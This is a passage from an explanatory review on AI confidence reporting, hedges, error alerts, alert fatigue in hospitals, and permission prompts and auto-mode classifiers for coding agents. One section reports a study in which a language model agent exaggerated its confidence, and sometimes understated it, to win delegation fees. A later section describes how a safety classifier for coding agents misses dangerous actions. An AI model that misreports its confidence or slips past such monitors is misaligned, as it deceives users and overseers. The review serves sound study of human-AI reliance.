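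*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence each time. After recalibration, stated confidence was the better guide to whether an answer was correct. On questions about detecting deception, however, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.5, meaning it distinguished right answers from wrong ones at roughly chance level.

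Self-assessment is least useful when a model is sure of a wrong answer. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the models made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty. But when they surrounded the right piece with look-alikes, errors rose from 19% to 50% and reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often settled on a single look-alike and were almost as confident in it. Such a model would presumably repeat its mistake if asked twenty times, so disagreement among its answers wouldn't expose the mistake either. A separate checker might, provided it isn't prone to the same mistakes.

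### Errors the user would otherwise miss

Accurate alerts can be useless if they mark only errors that the user already catches. Without a warning, the clerk in the earlier example accepts 18 of the AI's 20 errors. Alerts on only the two she already rejects would be correct but would not change her decisions.

Suppose instead that the alert marks 12 of the 94 recommendations she would have accepted, and she rejects all 12. If 9 of them are wrong, she catches 9 more errors, loses 3 good recommendations, and gets 84 claims right instead of 78. If only 2 are wrong, about what random marking would produce, she gets 70 right. Whether the alert helps her depends on how often it is correct when it marks a recommendation she would otherwise accept.

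The user also has to be able to do better than the AI on the cases it marks. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Decisions did not improve, because people also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

### The same hedge with good and bad targeting

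A language model can express doubt with a word like "might", with a number, or by declining to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) points out that earlier studies have conflated the verbal and numerical forms. The models in the puzzle game rarely expressed doubt unprompted. They asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model, and often just repeated the person's description.

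Poelitz and colleagues therefore tested the effect of having the AI express doubt. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges from the game, in which the AI was right on only about 36% of its moves. For each move, participants answered as if they were the person giving instructions, and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction.

Some participants saw only the AI's original message. Others also saw a precise description of the piece it had chosen, with or without a hedge (a phrase expressing uncertainty). In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to add the hedge to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct moves. In another, they added it wherever the model's stated beliefs were too spread out. A final group saw the original message and the board itself. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the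 average acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, hedge on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description, hedge from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message and board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | +0.07 |

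The two hedges had the same wording, and participants thought the AI sounded about equally unsure with either. The values of c are also practically equal, so both hedges made people about equally cautious. The hedges differed in d′, because most of the moves people rejected with the well-targeted hedge were wrong, while with the other they also rejected many right ones.

The model's own uncertainty was a poor basis for hedging. It led to hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. When a hedge appeared on a right move, 49% of participants accepted the move, compared with 87% when they saw only the description.

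Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such a hedge can do more harm than good. Overall acceptance of right moves and discrimination were both lower than with the description alone, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.14). No deployed system has the right answers in advance, so the well-targeted hedge shows what a nearly ideal alert could achieve. Also, participants were judging recordings, so a bad decision had no consequences in the game.

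The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, although it expressed no doubt. It gave people something to compare with the instruction. An insurance system could similarly state which date and policy clause it used.

Other research on hedges is harder to interpret. Poelitz and colleagues say that Kim and colleagues (2024) found that phrases like "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite the same work as evidence that hedges reduce over-reliance. Both descriptions would be true if the hedges had only made people more cautious, as warning A did with the clerk.

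### Numbers, passages and evidence

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment on how people use an AI's certainty, explanations and evidence. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, including the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and showed its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use its verdict or choose to do more research. They could also click to read the two documents behind the verdict, which opened in the same window.

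One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which quoted passages where the documents and the claim agreed or conflicted. The researchers had expected the quoted conflicts to help people notice errors.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
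| None | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. In all three groups, people were moderately good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory or hard to follow.

The percentages did influence people, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. But Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. The percentages therefore gave no indication of which verdicts were wrong. They were also not calibrated probabilities. For the windmill claim, the AI's verdict was "False" with 31% certainty. If that were the chance that the verdict was right, the claim would probably be true.

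Highlighting can also direct a user's attention, but Warren and colleagues cite studies in which highlights or similar cues barely improved people's ability to judge claims and could lead them to rely on wrong advice. Those highlights mark the words that most influenced the AI, which aren't necessarily the ones it got wrong. A highlight on a doubtful figure would be closer to an alert, so these results may not apply to it.

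Participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the evidence, compared with 52% on the explanation and 31% on the certainty figure. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In an earlier study that linked to outside sources, participants clicked on any of the links only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more because the documents were beside the verdict.

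Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group without them, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so the users most likely to accept an error may be less likely than others to open the document that would expose it. An alert could prompt them to open it, but this experiment didn't test one.

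The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions, because every group had access to it. Its setup also encouraged people to check the AI's verdict. Early testers had read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a busy clerk would have to do that research.

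### Which cases should a person decide?

A confidence score can also determine whether a case goes to a person at all. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for this and tested it in their fact-checking experiment. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x.

If x is 0.9, the AI's best answer is "true", and it will be right 90% of the time. If x is 0.2, its best answer is "false", and it will be right 80% of the time. The AI's own accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x, written max(x, 1 − x). To get as many correct decisions as possible, a designer should automate the cases where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x) and pass the cases where it is above to the user.

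Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 statements with the help of GPT-4o's assessments. The averages below are for three ranges of those assessments.

| Average AI assessment (x) | AI alone: max(x, 1 − x) | Person who sees x: V(x) | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

On the full curve, people did better than the AI when x was between about 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. Across all statements, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so neither difference would have been visible in the averages.

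V(x) also shows where people under-respond to the AI. Anyone can achieve an accuracy of max(x, 1 − x) just by following its assessment, so people who score lower must be overriding it too often. The participants did this on exactly the statements where the AI was confident. They also put less effort into those statements, as mentioned earlier, spending about 40% less time on a statement when x was 1 than when it was 0.5. They were overconfident too, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

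A second experiment with new participants tested the resulting designs. People were right 68.9% of the time without AI assessments and 72.3% with them. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its assessment, accuracy rose to 74.9%, slightly but significantly better than the AI alone. Hiding the assessment from people made almost no difference (74.7%). People can learn little from an assessment near 50%, so it was mainly useful for determining who should decide.

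The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, not on how the system words it or why the AI is uncertain. That was nearly true in this experiment, where the predictions for all five designs were within about two percentage points of the results. But V describes only these people on this task, so an insurer would have to estimate it again for its own clerks. The benefit of involving people may also shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

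The gains were small in the complementarity study too. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and sending some of its low-confidence questions to people raised this to 69.3%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Sending questions to people could help only on the 8.9% where the AI was wrong and people were right, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

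That study also gave people help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The improvement was significant only where the AI was right, and those questions account for about two-thirds of the overall gain. Participants also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Low confidence scores had identified hard questions, but seeing two possible answers was not enough for people to reliably recognise the AI's mistakes.

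### Cues triggered by the user's behaviour

An alert can also depend on what the user is doing. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) introduced cues that appear only when someone seems to be relying on a machine too much. The system compares the machine's chance of success with the user's. It displays a cue if the user's chance is higher but she chooses the machine anyway, and has done the same on at least one of her last two choices.

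They tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and inspecting the picture themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but a storm then reduced this to 50%, while people remained right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drop in reliability throughout.

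Participants who had only the indicator inspected 15% of the pictures themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. Among those who also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a drone with cartoon eyes had weaker effects, with shares of 37% to 42% in the storm. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the choice people were making.

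In the storm, d′ was 0.92 with the message and 0.38 with the indicator alone. This d′ measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished potholes from intact road, not how well people judged individual pieces of advice. It could have risen simply because people did more of the inspections themselves. Accuracy was 72% with the message and 60% without it, but the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant.

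The test also favoured the cues. They could appear only during the storm, when automatic inspection was always the worse choice, so participants never saw a mistaken cue. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants, who had steered the drone off course and run out of time. An insurer would find the rule harder to apply, because it would need to know the clerk's accuracy on each kind of claim. Without that, the system could not tell a clerk who accepts twenty recommendations out of habit from one who accepts them because they are right.

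Later systems try to predict the user's behaviour more closely. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) trains a model on the history of a person's work with the AI. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, the system compares how likely the person is to rely on the AI with and without a cue to decide whether to show one. The system is selective partly because watching a constant display adds to people's workload.

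*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses people's own reports of their trust. It found that very high or very low trust was associated with inappropriate reliance on the next recommendation, so its system intervenes only at those extremes. The system can therefore encourage users who reject too many recommendations and caution those who accept too many. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that continuously estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. When the gap between them exceeds a set threshold, the testbed warns the user and instructs the language model to adjust its behaviour.

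A trust estimate alone can't show which recommendation is wrong. A cue based on it might reach the clerk at the right time but flag a sound recommendation, and she would then need a way to check the claim before deciding.

### When the AI gains by sounding sure

The confidence scores described so far are all assumed to come from an AI that reports its uncertainty as well as it can. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) considers an AI agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, even if it fails at the task. Such an agent has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

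In their model, the user can complete a task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay a smaller fee to delegate it. Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to her, the effort of doing it herself is equivalent to losing 4, and the fee is 1. She gains 6 by doing the task herself. If she delegates it to an agent that will complete it with probability p, her expected gain is 10p − 1. Delegation is therefore better when p is above 0.7.

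Suppose that the agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. If it reports its confidence honestly, she delegates the easier half and gains an average of 8 on each of those tasks. But if it also claims high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, it succeeds on only about 68% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence. She would then do better to ignore the reports and do all the work herself.

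Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period version of their game, so the agent could always do at least as well by departing from it. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, because even easy tasks sometimes fail. The agent could then report high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty. It may sometimes understate its confidence instead. The user sees how well it performs only if she delegates, so it can hide a likely failure by getting her to refuse.

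The 56% in the example comes from their experiment with a language model in the agent's role. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any exaggeration could not come from misjudging its own ability. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive made its reports less calibrated and less informative.

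They calculate that this reporting would destroy 68% of what users could gain from delegating. About 71% of that loss comes from information the reports no longer contain, which users couldn't recover even if they knew exactly how the agent exaggerates. Recalibration has the same limit. The insurer could learn from experience that "95% sure" means right 70% of the time, but it still wouldn't know which of those recommendations came with exaggerated confidence.

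The researchers built the incentive into the game, so the experiment doesn't show that today's commercial assistants exaggerate to win work. Arghal and colleagues argue that nobody would have to design such an incentive, because training on human feedback can also produce manipulative behaviour. An insurer that pays its AI supplier for each claim the system handles would create the incentive directly. The insurer could lower the risk by basing its alerts on a checker from another supplier, whose fee doesn't depend on whether the clerk accepts the advice.

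## How often should an alert appear?

The insurer has to decide how doubtful a recommendation must be before the clerk sees an alert, whether the alerts are based on the AI's own confidence or on a separate checker. A lower threshold flags more of the AI's errors but also raises more false alarms about good advice.

### When a check is worth its cost

An alert prompts the clerk to check a recommendation, so it is worth showing if the check is worth making. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, L the loss that this avoids, and c the cost of checking. A check pays off only if the output is wrong and she fixes it, which happens with probability p × q. The insurer should therefore show an alert when

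p × q × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (q × L)

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, an uncorrected error takes 60 minutes to sort out later, and a check fixes 80% of errors. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 4%. A recommendation that is 95% likely to be right is still worth checking, because the check takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 2.4.

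The threshold falls to 0.4% if an error wastes 600 minutes and rises to 50% if it wastes 5. It also rises when errors are hard to recognise, reaching 33% if a check fixes only one error in ten. Dell'Acqua's condition for when a user should check is a special case of this threshold, in which checks always work and a right decision is worth 1.

Checking can also introduce errors, because the clerk may reject a correct recommendation. If she does this with 2% of the correct outputs she checks, and each error wastes the same 60 minutes, the threshold in the first example rises from about 4% to 6.5%.

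Under this rule, the insurer in the earlier example would have to put an alert on every claim, because its AI was wrong on 5% of motor claims and 42.5% of household claims, both above the 4% threshold. But a constant alert gives the clerk no more information than a general warning does, so the insurer might as well require a check on every claim. Selective alerts make sense only if the error rate for some outputs is below the threshold.

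### What changes when users ignore alerts

The rule also assumes that the clerk makes every check an alert calls for, but users who have seen many false alarms may start skipping some. To illustrate the effect, suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the insurer can choose between two detectors. All the numbers in this example are made up, including the shares of flags that users check.

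| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged (of 50) | 45 | 30 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | 190 | 19 |
| Flags that mark a real error | 19% | 61% |
| Flags that users check | 40% | 90% |
| Errors caught, if each check finds the error | 18 | 27 |
| Errors among unflagged outputs | 5 of 765 (0.7%) | 20 of 951 (2.1%) |

The sensitive detector flags only one correct output in five, yet four-fifths of its flags are false alarms. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so flagging even a modest share of them produces more false alarms than there are real errors to flag. The two detectors are about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones (d′ is 2.1 for the sensitive one and 2.3 for the strict one). They differ mainly in the threshold the insurer has set for flagging an output.

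If users checked every flag, the sensitive detector would catch 45 errors and the strict one 30. With the response rates in the table, the sensitive detector catches 18 and the strict one 27. The sensitive detector catches more errors only if users check more than 60% of its flags (27 ÷ 45). If the insurer also counts time, with each check taking 2 minutes and each caught error saving 60, users must check more than about 69% of its flags for it to be the better choice.

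The threshold rule would have favoured the wrong detector here. Suppose the sensitive detector flags everything the strict one does, plus another 186 outputs. Fifteen of those are errors, or 8%, well above the threshold of 3.3% that applies when every check works. Checking them all would save 528 minutes after subtracting the time for checks, and checking all of the strict detector's flags would save 1,702. But the additional flags reduce the share of all flags that users check from 90% to 40%:

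change in minutes saved = 0.4 × 528 − (0.9 − 0.4) × 1,702 ≈ −640

The first term is what users gain from the new alerts, and the second is what they lose by neglecting the old ones. An additional alert is therefore worth showing only if its benefit exceeds the harm it does by making users less likely to respond to the others. To find the best threshold, the insurer would need to know how quickly its clerks' response rate falls as false alarms increase.

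The example assumes that the clerk checks flags at random. If she can recognise many false alarms at a glance, the 40% of flags she checks might contain most of the real errors, and the sensitive detector could still be the better choice.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

A detector gives users information even when it shows no alert. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reported an experiment in which students sorted items in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. The results suggested that people trust a warning system in two ways, a distinction Meyer later developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. One is compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds,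 and the other is reliance, which Meyer uses in the narrower sense of taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. A clearer name for the second is "reliance on silence".

Ideally, users' compliance with alerts would depend only on how often alerts are right, and their reliance on silence only on how often unflagged outputs are right. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence.

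*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students doing two tasks at once. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened on 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others heard a spoken alert from an automatic monitor. Participants with an unreliable monitor knew which kind of error to expect.

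| | No monitor | Perfect monitor | Monitor with false alarms | Monitor with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced (of 40) | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (in 40 trials without a failure) | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Participants' d′ in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond to a correct alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

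As expected, participants whose monitor missed most failures still responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect monitor, but they didn't rely on its silence. When it missed a failure, they accepted the silence only 5% of the time, and they did worse on the joystick task because they were watching the gauge.

False alarms worsened how participants responded to both alerts and silence. Participants took four times as long to respond to a correct alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Their joystick control was also poor before any alert sounded, which suggests that they were checking the gauge then too. They didn't need to, because their monitor never missed a failure. They were worse at detecting failures than people who had no monitor.

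Each group had about eight people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Participants with the false-alarm monitor also heard 72 alerts, while those with the miss-prone one heard 8, so the interruptions themselves may have caused some of the disruption. Earlier experiments had produced similar evidence. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the instruments and away from their other tasks.

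People notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, yet this doesn't explain the asymmetry, which also appeared when both were equally visible. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after a red cue indicating it was there or a green cue indicating it wasn't, and were told after every trial whether they had been right. In two groups where 90% of the green cues were right, students relied on them when 95% of the red cues were right, but not when only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm.

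A false alarm takes two minutes to check. It can also make the clerk slower to act on the next real alert, and lead her to recheck recommendations that have no alert and don't need one.

### Alerts in hospitals

Doctors have worked with computer alerts for decades, and they dismiss most of them. These alerts typically warn about a doctor's own order, such as a prescription for two drugs that interact, so the evidence is about how people respond to alerts, not to AI advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

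They then analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. These clinicians had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations, and over 300,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

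Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so a 30% drop would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%.

If the first of these associations is causal, additional reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. One more would raise that to 4.2 but multiply the acceptance rate by 0.7, so clinicians would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total (4.2 × 0.7 = 2.9, compared with 3.2). This is the same reversal as in the example of the two detectors. However, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so clinicians with many reminders may have received less useful ones.

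They suggest that the response could reflect probability matching, the tendency to act on a cue about as often as it proves right. Users who did this would check 19% of the sensitive detector's flags, catching about 9 errors, and 61% of the strict detector's flags, catching about 18.

Researchers disagree about whether people also tire of an alert just because they have seen it for a long time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses fell from an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. They think this was because more patients were saying they had already had the vaccine. But they also cite a randomized study of alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle the question. If people tire of familiar alerts, a new design might help for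 a while, but if they are responding to how uninformative the alerts are, the hospital has to remove the useless ones.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of these overrides appear appropriate because the alerts are minor. Out of 100 alerts, doctors would therefore rightly dismiss about 76, wrongly dismiss 14 and accept 10. The high override rate mostly reflects poor alerts, but doctors still wrongly dismiss more alerts than they accept.

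People sometimes ignore alerts for reasons other than fatigue. One participant in the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on their system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved". Others complained about timing. Alerts that appear when a doctor opens a patient's record interrupt what she opened it to do, and she dismisses them quickly.

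Even a dismissed alert takes some time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system in which inpatient staff received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, which took up about 71 hours. That is roughly five seconds per alert, hardly long enough to review a prescription. At two minutes each, the alerts would have taken about 1,770 hours. According to the study, the optimal number of alerts is unknown.

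A hospital can often begin by fixing a few bad alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined one institution's 1,500 interruptive alerts and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 alerts about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

Another approach is to predict when an alert will be useful. Liang et al. (2025) argue that general alerts and ordering restrictions get in the way of appropriate care. They describe SmartAlert, a machine-learning system for reducing unnecessary repeat blood tests, which predicts which results will be stable and alerts doctors when another test would probably add no new information. They tested it in a randomized pilot across 9,270 hospital admissions. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*,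 a review, reports that ranking alerts by severity and suppressing them with machine learning have each proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

The best evidence that fewer alerts can work better comes from a trial of 9,887 patients in several intensive care units, which the German review also describes. Doctors received only the drug interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. The number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received fell by 12% to 14%. Patients also had shorter stays, and staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations that remained. The trial's protocol appears to be *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), which describes a design where whole units switched to the new alerts in stages. These results are more convincing than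 a lower override rate would be, because a hospital can lower that rate by removing alerts without making any patient safer.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

AI agents that write and run software can interrupt their users even more often. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. These permission prompts depend on the type of action, whether or not there is any sign of a mistake, so most concern harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. A later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

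A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention, since they should approve harmless commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the rejection rate for plans isn't directly comparable to the approval rate for commands.

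Better evidence comes from a test in which the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

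The decline looks like alert fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic was also testing the case for its own product, so outside researchers would need to repeat the study.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Alerts so frequent that users turn them off protect users less than rarer alerts that they leave on.

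In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. Simple rules still let through routine actions such as reading files. A separate AI classifier reviews the rest and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

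In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have caught 943. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

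The classifier involves the same trade-off as the insurer's detectors. Anthropic says it has a quick first stage that is biased towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first has flagged. In the company's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, while the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of genuinely overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

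Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. False alarms are also less disruptive here than they would be with a permission prompt, since the agent can often respond to a block by trying something else without interrupting anyone.

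The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and says someone who actually checks every action may be worse off with it.

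### When users take silence as proof

When alerts are rare, the opposite risk is that users stop checking outputs without one. Some of that trust is justified, because the lack of an alert is evidence that an output is right. In the example, 5% of all outputs are wrong, but only 2.1% of those the strict detector doesn't flag. That is below the threshold for checking, so the clerk is right to skip them. But if each error wasted 600 minutes instead of 60, the threshold would be about 0.3%, and every unflagged output would still need a check. A user who took the lack of an alert as proof would skip those checks.

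Good alerts can then leave the clerk catching fewer errors than before. Suppose she used to find 30 of the 50 errors on her own. With the strict detector, she finds 27 errors among the flagged outputs but misses all 20 in the others if she stops checking them. The alerts help a clerk who used to find fewer than 27 errors but harm one who used to find more, unless she keeps doing some of her own checking.

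People can learn to distrust silence if they find out about misses. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which just a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, whereas compliance fell only after a larger drop in the alerts' accuracy. Participants in the gauge experiment who knew that their monitor often missed failures also hardly trusted its silence. But those participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. An insurer that pays a fraudulent claim may never find out, so the clerk could go on trusting the detector's silence however many errors it misses.

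The insurer can supply some of the missing feedback by having someone check a random sample of unflagged claims. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about four errors, which is too few to measure the miss rate precisely but enough to show the clerk that unflagged claims can be wrong. The screen could also mark claims the detector can't assess, since they would otherwise look the same as claims it examined and didn't flag.

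Auto mode creates the same problem for programmers. Anthropic still recommends that they review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Permission prompts pause the work and remind them to do this. In auto mode, a dangerous action that the classifier misses goes ahead without a prompt, so programmers have to remember to review it themselves.

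## Does it help to make users decide first, or to let the AI withhold advice?

An alert leaves the AI's advice on the screen, where the clerk can still accept it after only a glance. The insurer could instead add a cognitive forcing step before she can accept it, or have the AI abstain on some claims. Both designs can keep people from following wrong advice, but both can also make them miss good advice, and each suits different users.

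### How a forcing step works

The clerk may have to enter her own decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait a set time for it, or click to request it. Or she may see the advice at once but have to answer a question about it, such as why it might be wrong.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) traces the idea of making users decide first to research on anchoring. Someone who has already formed a view has a starting point other than the AI's answer. The Greek teachers, for example, would have worked out a mark from the checklist before seeing the suggested 5. The same paper connects giving advice only on request with reactance, people's resistance to advice that feels pushed on them.

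*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests thinking of forcing as a change in the mental effort involved. The earlier example of Dell'Acqua's model shows how this could work. A check took effort worth 0.15 and the AI erred on 10% of claims, so the clerk checked nothing and could expect a payoff of 0.90 per claim. If she must first enter her own answer, suppose that this takes effort worth 0.08, all of which counts towards a check. Finishing the check then takes only another 0.07, less than the 0.10 chance of an error, so she finishes it. The insurer gets 100 correct decisions in 100 instead of 90, but her own payoff falls to 0.85, which gives her good reason to dislike the step even though it works.

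A compulsory wait has this effect only if she spends it examining the claim. If she just waits, she loses 0.08 and would still lose another 0.15 by checking, so she accepts the advice as before.

### The 2021 experiment

Doctors and pilots used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" before anyone applied similar methods to AI advice. Most later work builds on the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants made decisions with no AI, with one of two simpler designs that explained the AI's recommendation, or with one of three forcing designs, which had them decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or request it.

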